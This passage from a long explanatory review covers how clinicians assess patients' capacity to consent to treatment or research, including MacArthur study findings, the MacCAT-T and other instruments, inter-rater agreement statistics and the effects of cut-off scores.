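Average scores cannot show whether the same patients did badly on everything, so Grisso and Appelbaum classed a person as "impaired" on understanding at a score of 4 or lower out of 10, and on reasoning at 5 or lower out of 14. They chose these cut-offs so that fewer than 5 per cent of any control group would be classed as impaired. Their cut-off for appreciation was stricter than the one in the table above. Patients counted as impaired only if they scored 0 for acknowledging the disorder, or 2 or lower for acknowledging the value of treatment.

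| Impaired on | Schizophrenia | Depression | Heart disease | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 28.0% | 5.4% | 7.3% | 2.4% |
| Reasoning | 24.0% | 7.6% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Appreciation | 22.6% | 11.9% | 4.8% | not tested |
| At least one of the three | 52.0% | 23.8% | 12.2% | 4.0% |

(Grisso and Appelbaum give 2.4 per cent for appreciation in the heart group, but only the 4.8 per cent that Berg and colleagues give is consistent with the total of 12.2.)

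The researchers could not test the controls on appreciation, because the controls had no disorder to acknowledge. The bottom row is therefore an uneven comparison, since patients could fail on three abilities and controls on only two. Counting only understanding and reasoning, 38.7 per cent of schizophrenia patients were impaired on at least one, against 4.0 per cent of controls, which is still a very large difference. The only baseline for appreciation is the heart patients, and nobody knows how often healthy people would reject a doctor's well-founded account of them.

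These figures show that some people in a psychiatric hospital are able to decide about treatment. Nearly half of the schizophrenia patients and 76 per cent of the depressed patients were adequate on all three abilities. Testing the patients whom doctors had held back would have lowered those percentages, but would not have changed the scores of those who did well.

Different abilities were often impaired in different patients. Based on the published percentages, 39 of the 75 schizophrenia patients were impaired on at least one ability. Working back from the percentages for pairs of abilities, about 23 or 24 of them were impaired on only one, 13 to 15 on two, and one or two on all three. In the depression group, Hindmarch and colleagues count 5 patients impaired on understanding, 7 on reasoning and 11 on appreciation, but 22 on at least one, so almost nobody was impaired on two. In the heart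 group, apparently nobody was impaired on more than one.

Impairments in understanding and reasoning tended to occur together. About 10 of the schizophrenia patients were impaired on both, twice as many as one would expect if the two were unrelated. Impairments in appreciation and understanding showed no such tendency. About 4 patients were impaired on both, and chance alone would produce about 5.

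This is surprising, since a severe failure of understanding should impair appreciation too. The probable explanation is that Perceptions of Disorder covers less than appreciation as the model defines it. It tested roughly whether patients acknowledged that they were ill and that treatment could help, which they could do without following the five paragraphs. Ruth, the invented heart patient who thought her operation was an injection, would have scored badly on understanding, yet she agreed with both points.

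### What the overlap means for the order in which abilities fail

Grisso and Appelbaum's companion paper, *Comparison of standards for assessing patients' capacities to make treatment decisions*, reports that the data did not support a hierarchy of legal standards. Earlier writers had often ranked the standards, with expressing a choice lowest, then understanding, then appreciation or reasoning, so that a patient who failed a lower standard should also fail the higher ones. Berg and colleagues still regard expressing a choice as a threshold, but they found that tests of the other three abilities identified different, partly overlapping groups of people as impaired.

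The same finding shows that the abilities, at least as these instruments measured them, did not fail in one fixed order, even among patients with the same diagnosis. About 17 of the 21 schizophrenia patients who were impaired on understanding were adequate on appreciation, so appreciation did not always fail first. Nor did understanding, since about 13 of the 17 who were impaired on appreciation were adequate on understanding. Some of the mismatch must be measurement error, because a patient near a cut-off could score on either side of it, but error is unlikely to account for so much of it.

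One ability may still fail most often in a given group, but which one differed between diagnoses. It was appreciation in depression and understanding in heart disease. In schizophrenia it was also understanding, but only by a few patients, and that ranking depends on the cut-offs. If a score of 3 or lower for acknowledging the disorder had counted as impaired, appreciation would have been impaired in at least 34.7 per cent of the patients with schizophrenia and would have moved from last place to first, unless the researchers had also relaxed the other two cut-offs. Berg and colleagues infer from the similar percentages that the three standards are about equally demanding. That inference is weak because the researchers defined impairment on every measure as an unusually low score, which tends to produce similar percentages whatever the abilities require. The finding that different people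 failed different measures is less affected by this problem.

The study did not follow patients as they became ill. Its main results come from one session with each person, so they can't show whether a patient with poor appreciation and good understanding lost appreciation first or will never lose another ability. Establishing the order in which patients lose these abilities would require testing the same people repeatedly as they declined.

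### What the results imply for law and practice

Different patients are impaired in different abilities, so a legislature's choice of standard changes who loses the right to decide. Under the study's cut-offs, a law that required only understanding would disqualify 28 per cent of these schizophrenia patients. Adding appreciation would raise this to 45.3 per cent, and adding reasoning would raise it to 52 per cent. Berg and colleagues think this is a strong reason to include appreciation. They are less sure about reasoning, because it adds few patients and a court might confuse it with making a reasonable choice. They suggest that a jurisdiction worried about this confusion could require reasoning only in exceptional cases, such as choices among many complex options.

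Their argument assumes that the additional patients cannot decide. The study did not establish this, because its cut-offs mark scores that are rare, not scores too low for making a decision. Grisso and Appelbaum themselves warn against reading the results as findings of legal incompetence. They suspect that few people a court would find incompetent could do well on all the measures, but that a court would find many low scorers competent. Kirk and Bersoff, in *How Many Procedural Safeguards Does It Take to Get a Psychiatrist*, object that American standards are already stricter than they need to be and that relying on the MacArthur instruments could make them stricter still, to the disadvantage of psychiatric patients who refuse treatment.

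Grisso and Appelbaum did not recommend the three instruments for ordinary clinical use, because the instruments were long and described a standard case of the disorder rather than the patient's own situation. For these reasons, they went on to develop the shorter MacCAT-T.

Refusal of treatment is also a poor guide to who is impaired. Grisso and Appelbaum cite a large study in which about 7 per cent of psychiatric inpatients refused treatment. In their own sample, 23 to 52 per cent of schizophrenia patients were impaired, depending on the standard. Most of the impaired patients must therefore have agreed to treatment, and doctors seldom question the capacity of a patient who agrees with them.

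## How the MacCAT-T and other instruments work

Grisso, Appelbaum and Hill-Fotouhi introduced the shorter interview in *The MacCAT-T* (1997). It is semi-structured, so the clinician covers fixed topics and rates the answers by fixed rules, but fills in the facts from the patient's case. The interview takes 15 to 25 minutes by most estimates.

### The interview step by step

Before the interview, the clinician prepares a disclosure. For Ruth, the invented patient with a narrowed heart valve, it would cover what is wrong with the valve, how the disease will progress, what the surgeon proposes, the likely benefits and risks, and the alternative of taking tablets. According to *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT‐T and MacCAT‐CR* (Karneboge, von Boehn and Haberstroh, 2025), the manual tells clinicians to concentrate on the two or three most important features, benefits and risks of a treatment.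 The interview tests whether Ruth has grasped the central parts of the surgeon's full explanation and does not replace that explanation.

The clinician assesses understanding first. She describes Ruth's condition and asks her to explain it back in her own words, then does the same for the operation and for its benefits and risks. Each topic is worth up to 2 points, so the scale runs from 0 to 6. If a topic contains several facts, the clinician averages their ratings so that a longer disclosure adds no extra points.

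To test appreciation, the clinician asks Ruth whether she believes she has this condition and whether she thinks the operation might help her. If she says no, the clinician asks why, since her reason could be sensible or delusional. Ruth has to recognise that the operation could help her, but she does not have to want it. The two items together are scored from 0 to 4.

*Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease* describes the four items on the reasoning scale. The clinician asks which option Ruth prefers and why, and notes whether she mentions any consequences, compares the options and foresees effects on her everyday life. In the Brazilian version used for *Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms Impact Clinical Competence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, a patient gets credit on one item only for consequences that were not in the disclosure, so she cannot earn those points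 by repeating what she has heard. At the end, Ruth states her choice again, and the clinician checks whether it follows from her reasons. This is the fourth item, and it brings the scale's maximum to 8. The clinician scores the clarity of the choice separately, from 0 to 2.

### Scoring one patient

Suppose Ruth gives the answers below. A rating of 2 means an answer is adequate, 1 means it is partly sufficient, and 0 means it is insufficient.

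| Item | Ruth's answer | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding: condition | "One of my heart valves has gone narrow. It makes me breathless, and it'll finish me off in a few years." | 2 |
| Understanding: treatment | "The surgeon does something to my heart while I'm asleep." | 1 |
| Understanding: benefits and risks | "I'd breathe better and live longer, unless I had a stroke or died on the table." | 2 |
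| Appreciation: condition | "Oh, I've got it. I can't climb my own stairs." | 2 |
| Appreciation: treatment | "It works for other people, but my neighbour has paid the surgeon to botch mine." | 0 |
| Reasoning: consequences | "With the tablets I'd feel a bit better for a while." | 2 |
| Reasoning: comparison | "Tablets won't fix the valve, but they can't kill me the way a botched operation could." | 2 |
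| Reasoning: everyday life | "I'd be at home, I suppose." | 1 |
| Reasoning: consistency | She prefers the tablets because she expects the surgeon to harm her. | 2 |
| Choice | "I'll have the tablets." | 2 |

Ruth scores 5 out of 6 on understanding, 2 out of 4 on appreciation, 7 out of 8 on reasoning and 2 out of 2 on choice. She loses a point on understanding because she doesn't say that the surgeon would replace the valve, and a point on reasoning because her answer about everyday life is vague. Her belief about the neighbour lowers only her appreciation score. She still gets full marks for consistency, because it makes sense for someone who expects a botched operation to prefer tablets.

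### Why the interview gives no total score

Ruth's ratings add up to 16 out of 20. A patient who got 1 on every item would total 10. His grasp of everything would be hazy, but none of his beliefs would be badly wrong, and he might well be able to decide. Ruth probably can't, because her refusal rests on the one belief that earned her a 0. A total would rank the two patients in the wrong order because it lets high ratings on other abilities make up for a missing one, which the four-abilities model doesn't allow.

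The manual sets no cut-off for the separate scales either. The level of understanding required depends on the decision and the local law. The same score can also mean different things, because each clinician writes a different disclosure. For example, 4 out of 6 on a short explanation of a painkiller is a poorer performance than 4 out of 6 on an explanation of heart surgery.

Di Fazio, Morena and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent*, count the lack of a score that determines capacity as a limitation, since the clinician still has to combine the results with clinical observation, a psychological evaluation and the patient's history. The lack of such a score is also inconvenient for researchers, who often need to sort people into two groups. In *Coercion, competence, and consent in offenders with personality disorder*, the research assistants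 who gave the interview also separately judged whether each person was competent. Other researchers have set their own cut-offs.

### Choosing the facts for a decision

Clinicians and researchers can fit the interview to different decisions. In the offenders' version, interviewers explained the diagnosis of personality disorder, its course and its effects on behaviour, and then offered group and individual therapy. For *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer*, researchers in Germany interviewed patients by telephone after their doctors had informed them and before treatment began. The drawback is that somebody has to choose which facts to present each time, and two clinicians may choose differently.

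Karneboge and colleagues tried to settle which capacity instrument to use for lecanemab and donanemab, two antibody drugs for early Alzheimer's disease. The drugs clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain, and slow decline somewhat. They can also cause brain swelling and small brain bleeds, known as amyloid-related imaging abnormalities (ARIA). Patients with early Alzheimer's disease may be losing capacity, but families and doctors sometimes assume from the diagnosis alone that a patient has lost it.

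The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts vote, see how the group voted, and vote again. They invited 120 people, mostly clinicians at German memory clinics. Twenty-five voted in the first round and 21 in the second. The researchers listed 36 facts about lecanemab and 31 about donanemab from the drugs' prescribing information, and the experts chose three features, two benefits, and two risks for each drug.

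For lecanemab, the panel decided that an assessor should test whether patients understand that:

- they would have an infusion every two weeks
- the infusion goes into a vein, at the clinic
- they would have three to five brain scans in the first year
- the drug reduced cognitive decline by 25 to 47 per cent compared with placebo
- it reduced functional decline by 37 per cent
- 3 per cent of patients get ARIA with symptoms, which can include headache, confusion and trouble walking
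- 20 to 26 per cent react to the infusion, for example with fever or nausea.

In the second round, every item had the support of at least 80 per cent of the panel. Some of that agreement probably arose because the experts had just seen which facts were popular. The share who picked the figure for symptomatic ARIA with lecanemab rose from 20 per cent in the first round to 81 per cent in the second. The vote shows that the panel could agree on a list, but it is weaker evidence that these are the facts patients most need.

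The omissions are more worrying. In the second round, nobody chose severe bleeding in the brain, which affected 0.7 per cent of patients on lecanemab and 0.1 per cent on placebo. Nobody in either round chose donanemab's increased risk of death, listed as 0.1 per cent compared with none on placebo. A patient could get full marks for understanding donanemab without knowing that it might kill her. Karneboge and colleagues stress that the list is meant to follow a full explanation of the treatment, so her doctor should have told her. But the assessor would not find out whether she had understood this risk, and many people would consider a small risk of death more important than the number of brain scans.

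The final items describe donanemab's benefits only in relative figures, such as a 28 per cent reduction in functional decline, although one expert wanted patients to hear what that means in absolute terms. The expert added that the reduction's clinical relevance was unclear. A patient who correctly repeats "28 per cent" may not know how much longer she could expect to manage at home.

A ready-made list saves work. Karneboge and colleagues regard tailoring the MacCAT-T interview to each case as a significant obstacle to its use, and they cite a survey in which only 4 per cent of psychiatrists used it in practice. They also point out that it relies heavily on verbal recall. Someone with dementia may follow an explanation but be unable to retell it a minute later, which lowers their score for understanding even though their main difficulty is memory.

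### Interviews about taking part in research

The MacCAT-CR, the parallel interview for consent to clinical research, reduces this problem by giving people cards with the information for each section. *Promoting successful participation of people living with Alzheimer's disease and related dementias* reports that it has 21 items and takes about 20 minutes. *Decision-making capacity for research participation among addicted people* used a version about an invented drug trial, with 13 questions on understanding worth up to 26 points in total. The research interview needs more questions on understanding than the treatment interview because volunteers have to understand how the study works as well as what the drug may do to them.

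Researchers assessing many volunteers may prefer the University of California, San Diego Brief Assessment of Capacity to Consent (UBACC), which takes under five minutes. *Patient reported measures of informed consent for clinical trials* counts four questions on understanding, five on appreciation and one on reasoning. One question asks whether the person believes the project is mainly research or mainly treatment, and another asks whether they have to take part if they don't want to. The investigators decide beforehand which answers earn 0, 1 or 2 points, and staff without clinical training can then ask the questions.

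Unlike the MacArthur interviews, the UBACC has a total score, out of 20, and a suggested cut-off of 14.5. *A culturally adapted brief intervention for post-traumatic stress disorder*, the protocol for a trial in Botswana, adopts both. The total has the weakness described above, because the only reasoning question asks what makes the person want to consider the study. Someone who reasons very badly therefore loses at most 2 points and can pass comfortably. That may be tolerable in a quick screen for a low-risk study, but not in the final assessment of capacity to consent to a dangerous one.

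### Other instruments for treatment decisions

The Capacity to Consent to Treatment Instrument (CCTI) resembles the MacCAT-T but gives everyone the same invented cases, one about a brain tumour and one about a blockage in the heart. This makes scores easier to compare between people and means the clinician doesn't have to write a disclosure. However, invented cases are less suited to assessing appreciation. Ruth can imagine having a brain tumour, but her answers would not show what she believes about her own valve or surgeon.

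The Hopkins Competency Assessment Test is even less connected to the patient's own decision. According to FPnotebook, an online medical reference, it consists of a four-paragraph essay followed by questions, and a non-clinician can give it in ten minutes. It can show that a person follows a written explanation, but Ruth might do very well on it because she understands nearly everything, even though she believes something absurd about her surgeon.

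The *Aid To Capacity Evaluation (ACE)*, from the University of Toronto, assesses the patient's actual situation. Its first four domains test whether she understands her medical problem, the proposed treatment, any alternatives, and the option of refusing. The next two test whether she appreciates the "reasonably foreseeable consequences" of accepting and of refusing, wording close to that of Ontario's statute. The seventh assesses whether depression or psychosis is affecting her decision, with sample questions such as "Do you have any hope for the future?" The form has no separate item for comparing the options.

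Scoring on the ACE depends on how much help the patient needs. The assessor marks "yes" if she answers open questions appropriately, "unsure" if she needs repeated prompting with closed questions, and "no" if prompting fails. The assessor writes down her exact words and then chooses one of four verdicts, from definitely capable to definitely incapable. There is no middle option, and an assessor who remains uncertain should lean towards capable, in keeping with the legal presumption of capacity. *Does this patient have medical decision making capacity*, a review of instruments for physicians, judged the ACE the best available.

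Ruth would probably get a "yes" on most of the first six domains. She can describe the foreseeable consequences of the operation, including the good ones, so her belief about the neighbour might not come out until the seventh, where the assessor asks whether she trusts her doctor and whether anyone is trying to harm her. The instructions forbid a finding of incapacity based on that domain alone and recommend an independent assessment even when the assessor is sure the patient has a delusion. This is a sensible safeguard, though it means the ACE alone cannot settle whether a patient like Ruth has capacity.

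The Swiss U-Doc is more a guide to making and recording a judgement than a test. It accompanies the Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences' *Medical-ethical guidelines* (2019). It covers all four abilities, as well as the patient's values, emotions and life history, and any internal or external pressure on her. The form, *Decision-making capacity evaluation*, requires the assessor to name a legal ground from the Swiss Civil Code, such as mental disorder or intoxication, and to declare that they have reflected on their own values and conflicts of interest. This declaration may prompt an honest clinician to think again, but someone unaware of a bias can sign it in good faith.

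Each of these instruments concerns a single decision, real or invented. Di Fazio and colleagues propose a scale, the Evaluation of Informed Consent to Treatment (EICT), that instead assesses how patients normally behave when they have a health problem. They do so because an Italian judge can appoint a "support administrator" to help a person in particular areas of life, and needs some general indication of what that person can manage. For a single treatment decision, the scale is hard to reconcile with the principle that capacity is relative to the decision. Ruth may have handled every past illness sensibly and still be unable to decide about this operation.

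### What instruments count as appreciation

*Assessment of decisional capacity* covers 23 instruments for treatment decisions, most of them based on the four abilities. Instruments test appreciation in two ways. The MacCAT-T tests whether the patient acknowledges her illness and possible treatments, while the CCTI and the ACE test whether she can anticipate the consequences of a decision. The U-Doc tests both. Two other instruments also assess distrust of medical staff.

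Instruments define the abilities differently. The MacCAT-T, for example, counts foreseeing consequences as part of reasoning. Anyone comparing studies to find out which ability patients lose most often therefore has to check which instrument each study used.

The review's main purpose was to find an instrument for requests for assisted suicide, in which another person helps but the patient takes the final action. Many guidelines and commentators call for a formal assessment of these requests from the start, even when nothing suggests incapacity. Six of the 23 instruments covered all four abilities and could address the person's actual decision. The review analysed five of them, because the sixth, the Dundrum Capacity Ladders, could not be obtained.

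None of the five instruments suited requests for assisted suicide without adjustment, because all of them assume that an ill person is choosing a treatment. Some countries allow assisted suicide for people who are not ill, such as an elderly person who no longer wishes to live. The MacCAT-T's two appreciation items, about the disorder and the benefit of treatment, would not apply to such a person. The Competency Interview Schedule fits worse, because it was written for psychiatric patients offered electroconvulsive therapy and includes a question about whether the staff expect the patient to stay in hospital. The Bedside Capacity Assessment Tool is also a poor fit for complex cases, and its developers advise against using it for them. The Assessment of Capacity to Consent to Treatment uses visual aids to explore values and social circumstances, but it too begins from a medical problem. The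 U-Doc comes closest, since an assessor can reword some of its items for a decision that isn't medical.

The reviewers leave open whether these requests need a different standard or just new wording. New wording looks sufficient for understanding, which requires the person to know what the drug will do and what else might relieve their suffering. Appreciation is harder to adapt. The clinician can check the scans when Ruth denies that she has a bad valve, but has no similar way to check a healthy 85-year-old man's claim that nothing good lies ahead of him.

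### Long interviews and shorter substitutes

In *Measures of healthcare decision-making ability in cognitive aging*, Mather, Ece and colleagues (2025) reviewed the measures researchers used with people over 45 in 189 articles from 2018 to 2023. They found 86 measures related to healthcare decisions, but only 18 directly assessed a person's ability to make such decisions. The others covered topics such as regret, satisfaction with a decision or health literacy. The MacCAT-T was the most common of the 18, appearing in 22 articles.

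The Decision Making Competence Assessment Tool was the second most common, appearing in 12 articles. Each of its healthcare questions has a correct answer, which people can deduce by weighing the features of health insurance plans. This makes scoring easy, but Mather and colleagues warn that tests with fixed answers often depend on knowledge of the health system, which puts people with less access to education or healthcare at a disadvantage. Questionnaires that ask people to rate their own ability are quicker still, but one based on the four abilities agreed poorly with a standard interview, especially among people with impaired capacity, whom an assessor most needs to identify.

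Mather and colleagues want a short, standardised test that covers all four abilities and can detect early decline. Such a test would be useful for screening, but much of the MacCAT-T's length comes from adapting the questions to the patient and following up her answers. Ruth revealed her belief about the neighbour only when the clinician asked whether the operation would help her and why not. A multiple-choice test could have detected that delusion only if it were one of the options. More than 90 per cent of the articles also contained nothing about the reliability or validity of the measures they used, so a measure's popularity is a poor guide to its quality.

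## Agreement between assessors, validity and cut-off scores

Ruth, the invented heart patient, scored 0 on one appreciation item because she believed her neighbour had paid the surgeon to botch her operation. Another clinician might have scored the same answer 1, or scored it 0 and still concluded that she could decide. Whether Ruth is allowed to decide should not depend on which clinician assesses her. Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which different assessors give the same rating to the same person.

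### How researchers measure agreement

The simplest measure of agreement between two assessors is the percentage of patients on whom they agree. It overstates reliability, because two doctors who decided by tossing coins would agree about half the time. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement.

At the Maudsley Hospital in London, two research psychiatrists each interviewed the same 55 newly admitted psychiatric patients. One judged that 24 of them lacked the capacity to decide about their medication, and the other judged that 25 did. They agreed on 50 patients, or 90.9 per cent. Now suppose each psychiatrist had handed out the same number of verdicts at random. Both would have found incapacity in 24/55 × 25/55 of the patients, which is 19.8 per cent, and capacity in 31/55 × 30/55, which is 30.7 per cent. Chance alone would therefore produce about 50.6 per cent agreement. Kappa divides the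 agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

kappa = (0.909 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506) = 0.82

By a common convention, a kappa above 0.8 indicates near-perfect agreement, 0.6 to 0.8 substantial agreement, and 0.4 to 0.6 moderate agreement. These labels can mislead, since the two psychiatrists with a kappa of 0.82 still reached opposite conclusions about one patient in eleven.

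Agreement on scale scores has to be measured differently, since a 5 and a 6 are closer than a 1 and a 6. Weighted kappa counts small disagreements less than large ones. The intraclass correlation estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between patients rather than between raters. It reaches 1 when the raters give identical scores. It also tends to be higher in a group that mixes very able and very impaired patients, because the differences between such patients are large compared with a one-point disagreement between raters.

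### Clinicians without scoring rules

In *Consistency of physician judgments of capacity to consent in mild Alzheimer's disease* (1997), five physicians experienced in assessing people with dementia watched videotaped interviews with 29 people who had mild Alzheimer's disease and 16 healthy older people. Without knowing who had the diagnosis, they judged whether each person was competent to consent to treatment. Agreement was 98 per cent for the healthy people but only 56 per cent for the patients. The kappa for the patients was 0.14, not significantly different from chance, and seven of the ten pairs of physicians differed significantly.

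The interviewer asked everyone standardised questions and all five physicians saw the same answers, so their disagreement must have come from how they judged those answers. Agreement is hard to reach in mild Alzheimer's disease because many patients are neither clearly able nor clearly unable to decide, but these are the patients a hospital is most likely to want assessed.

A later and larger American study found somewhat better agreement. Five experienced psychiatrists judged 555 videotaped interviews with 188 people who had Alzheimer's disease. The interviews concerned three decisions: appointing someone to make research decisions for them, joining a drug trial and joining a trial of brain surgery. Kappas for the whole group ranged from 0.40 to 0.45, and those for pairs of psychiatrists from 0.17 to 0.64. Some psychiatrists were stricter than others, and they were only moderately consistent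 with their own earlier judgments. Training might bring their standards closer together, but it would first require a decision about how strict the standard should be.

Di Fazio and colleagues asked a psychiatrist, a forensic psychiatrist, a geriatrician, an anaesthetist and a medico-legal doctor to interview 34 outpatients with schizophrenia in whatever way they chose and rate each ability from 0 to 100. Correlations between pairs of specialists ranged from −0.01 (no relationship) to 0.65. However, each specialist used an invented scenario from their own field, so a patient discussed different decisions with the anaesthetist and the geriatrician. If capacity depends on the decision, some of the differences in ratings may have been correct.

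### Agreement with the MacCAT-T

*The MacCAT-T* reported high inter-rater reliability when the interview's developers tested it on 40 patients recently admitted with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder and 40 matched people from the community.

In *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment*, Bilanakis, Vratsista and colleagues (2013) tested the translation on 39 psychiatric inpatients. Three consultant psychiatrists each interviewed 13 of them and rated the other 26 from recordings. The intraclass correlation between their ratings was 1 (perfect agreement) for appreciation, 0.99 for understanding, 0.98 for reasoning and 0.96 for expressing a choice.

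These figures are close to the maximum, but they measure agreement about one recorded conversation. A clinician who interviewed the patient separately might have asked a different follow-up question or found the patient less tired. The Maudsley study allowed for this by having two psychiatrists conduct separate interviews one to seven days apart. Their weighted kappas were 0.71 for appreciation, 0.65 for understanding, 0.54 for reasoning and 0.33 for expressing a choice.

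These figures are all lower than the 0.82 for the final yes-or-no verdict. One reason may be that the psychiatrists based the verdict on an ordinary clinical interview as well as the MacCAT-T. The 0.82 is therefore the agreement two trained people reached using both, and the study did not test how well they would have agreed without the instrument. Comparing this with the 0.14 for mild Alzheimer's disease exaggerates the instrument's benefit, because the patients were different too. The Maudsley wards offer a closer comparison, since the researchers also asked a member of each patient's clinical team, usually a nurse, for a verdict. The kappa between the team members and the interviewers averaged 0.51.

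Three senior psychiatrists and a psychologist then read transcripts of the Maudsley interviews and judged each patient's capacity. With the first interviewer's transcripts alone, their average kappa was 0.60. With the second interviewer's transcripts, they also received summaries of about 200 words on why each patient had come into hospital, their psychiatric history and their risk of harming themselves or others. The average rose to 0.84. The panel had more practice by then, which may explain part of the rise. They may also have agreed more because they all reacted to the same alarming information about a patient's risk of harming someone, which is not one of the four abilities. In a group of 40 general medical patients at a teaching hospital, raters working from transcripts reached an average kappa of 0.76.

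The Maudsley panel met to discuss the cases that had divided them and traced most of the disagreement to appreciation and reasoning. Suppose Ruth says early in the interview that her surgeon is probably a decent man, and ten minutes later that he has taken her neighbour's money. A lenient assessor would treat the first remark as proof that she can appreciate her situation, while a strict one would treat the change as proof that she cannot reliably appreciate it. The panel split in the same way over patients whose arguments were sound in places and contradictory in others. Neither the model nor the English statute specifies how much inconsistency amounts to incapacity. The panel also suspected a bias towards finding capacity in patients who accepted treatment.

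None of these studies tested how far clinicians agree on what to tell the patient. The Maudsley psychiatrists, for example, took their facts about each drug from standard leaflets. On an ordinary ward, one clinician might mention a rare but fatal side effect and another might leave it out, so the same patient could get different scores even if both clinicians followed the rating rules. The list that Karneboge and colleagues drew up would prevent this for two Alzheimer's drugs, but most treatments have no such list.

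### Why validity is harder to show

Assessors can agree with one another and still be wrong. For example, doctors who took every refusal of treatment as proof of incapacity would agree almost perfectly. An instrument is valid only if it measures what it is meant to measure, which here is whether the person can make the decision.

Researchers cannot check a capacity instrument against a later physical finding, as they can check a test for a disease against what a surgeon or pathologist finds. The quality of a patient's choice does not show whether the patient has capacity, because people with capacity may choose badly and others may choose well by luck. Researchers therefore check an instrument indirectly, by comparing its results with experts' judgments or another instrument's results, or by testing whether groups they expect to differ get different scores.

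Researchers most often check an instrument's validity against expert judgements, although experts often disagree. Researchers have also interpreted the results inconsistently. In several studies of older patients, including one that used the MacCAT-T, scores did not match physicians' judgements of the patients' overall competence, and the researchers concluded that the physicians had overlooked impairment. They may have been right, but if a match counts in favour of the instrument and a mismatch counts against the physicians, the comparison cannot show that the instrument is wrong.

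Di Fazio and colleagues checked their new scale, the EICT, against the MacCAT-T. The correlations were high for reasoning (0.92) and understanding (0.87), and lower for appreciation (0.61), which the EICT calls "evaluating", and expressing a choice (0.57). Both instruments are built on the same four abilities, so if the four-abilities model leaves out something a person needs in order to decide, neither will measure it, even if their scores agree. The lower figure for appreciation is unsurprising, because the EICT's items on evaluating include judging whether information is reliable, while the MacCAT-T assesses whether patients accept that they are ill and that treatment might help.

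Comparing groups can also mislead. In *Translation and validation of a German version of the Hopkins Competency Assessment*, Keppeler, Jabat and colleagues (2026) gave the test to 110 psychiatric inpatients in Zurich and 32 hospital staff. Participants read and heard an essay about informed consent, then answered ten questions. Those who got fewer than eight right tried again with a simpler version, up to twice. All the staff scored full marks on the first attempt. Among the patients, 68 passed on the first attempt, 20 on the second and 6 on the third, while 16 never passed.

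Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a test's items rise and fall together, was 0.88. That is good, but a test can reach this value without measuring capacity. The gap between staff and patients is also weak evidence of validity, because it could reflect familiarity with hospitals. The essay explains patients' right to refuse a procedure and to name someone to decide for them, which nurses and social workers deal with at work. Keppeler and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent verification of who had capacity, so they kept the original test's cut-off instead of working out their own. They recommend the German version only for screening.

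Bilanakis and colleagues supported the validity of their translation partly by comparing their patients' scores with those from the 1997 study. The scores were quite different, with 78 per cent of the American patients but only 38.5 per cent of the Greek ones getting full marks for appreciation. The Greek psychiatrists suggest that this is because they saw patients sooner after admission, before treatment had had time to work. That is plausible, and the diagnoses also differed, but even if these factors explain the gap, the comparison does little to show that the translation measures the right thing.

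### What a cut-off does

To decide from a score whether someone has capacity, assessors need a cut-off. One way to set it is to see how healthy people score and draw the line just below them, as Grisso and Appelbaum did in the MacArthur study. Another is to ask experts which people lack capacity and find the score that best separates those people from the rest. *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent* applied both methods to the same patients. On at least one ability, 31 patients (84 per cent) fell short by the first method and 23 (62 per cent) by the second. The first method was probably stricter because most of the healthy people had perfect scores, so even an ordinary lapse could put a patient below the cut-off.

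Researchers knew little about how the choice of cut-off affects who counts as impaired, so *Prevalence and correlates of adequate performance on a measure of abilities* (2007) compared three standards for the MacCAT-CR, the interview about taking part in research, in patients with schizophrenia. Investigators often use such cut-offs to identify volunteers who need more teaching or a fuller assessment. A strict cut-off does less harm in that role than it would if it decided whether a volunteer had capacity.

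Di Fazio and colleagues set the EICT's cut-off between the average scores of the patients and those of healthy people, weighting each average by how widely that group's scores varied. Applied to the published averages, their formula gives a cut-off of about 2.3 out of 4 for each ability. The scale labels a score of 2 "sufficient", so, strangely, a patient with sufficient ability on every item would fall below the cut-off. The cut-off classed 23 of the 34 outpatients as unable to give informed consent to treatment, although all 34 were clinically stable and the researchers had accepted their consent to take part in the study.

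The most informative work on cut-offs came from CATIE, a large American trial of antipsychotic drugs. Researchers gave the MacCAT-CR to 91 people with severe mental illness, most of whom had schizophrenia, and to 40 people without psychosis. Fifty-five of the patients were taking part in the trial, and everyone else imagined being invited to join it. Psychiatrists who did not know the scores then watched 101 of the interviews, and the majority view of three psychiatrists determined whether each person was classed as having capacity. They judged that 25 people lacked capacity, including 7 of the 55 in the trial. Agreement among the psychiatrists was imperfect (group kappa 0.69), so their judgments were a somewhat uncertain standard for testing cut-offs.

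The table applies four possible cut-offs on the understanding scale, which runs from 0 to 26. The counts follow from the study's published percentages.

| Classed as lacking capacity at or below | Correctly classed, of the 25 who lacked capacity | Wrongly classed, of the 76 who had it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 14 | 0 |
| 18 | 20 | 6 |
| 21 | 22 | 24 |
| 23 | 25 | 40 |

A cut-off of 15 disqualifies no one who is capable of making the decision, but it misses 11 of the 25 people who are not. Identifying all 25 requires a cut-off of 23, which would disqualify more than half of the capable people. The researchers found no score on any scale that avoided both errors. The choice of cut-off therefore depends on which error is worse, and that may differ between a blood test and brain surgery.

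The right cut-off also depends on how common incapacity is among the people tested. Suppose 1,000 people volunteer for a study and 100 of them lack capacity. A cut-off of 21 would correctly exclude 88 of these but would also exclude about 284 capable volunteers, so fewer than a quarter of those excluded would lack capacity. CATIE used a cut-off of 15. In the same group, that would let through 44 people who lack capacity, about 5 per cent of those who passed. But if half the volunteers lacked capacity, nearly a third of those who passed at 15 would lack it.

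Understanding scores matched the psychiatrists' verdicts better than the other scales did. A randomly chosen person the panel found capable will have a higher understanding score than a randomly chosen person it found incapable about 94 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 85 per cent for appreciation and 80 per cent for reasoning. Understanding does not necessarily matter most for capacity, however. Its scale has 13 items, compared with three for appreciation and four for reasoning, and longer scales usually measure more precisely. The psychiatrists may also have relied on understanding because it is the easiest ability to judge from a video.

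### Language models as assessors

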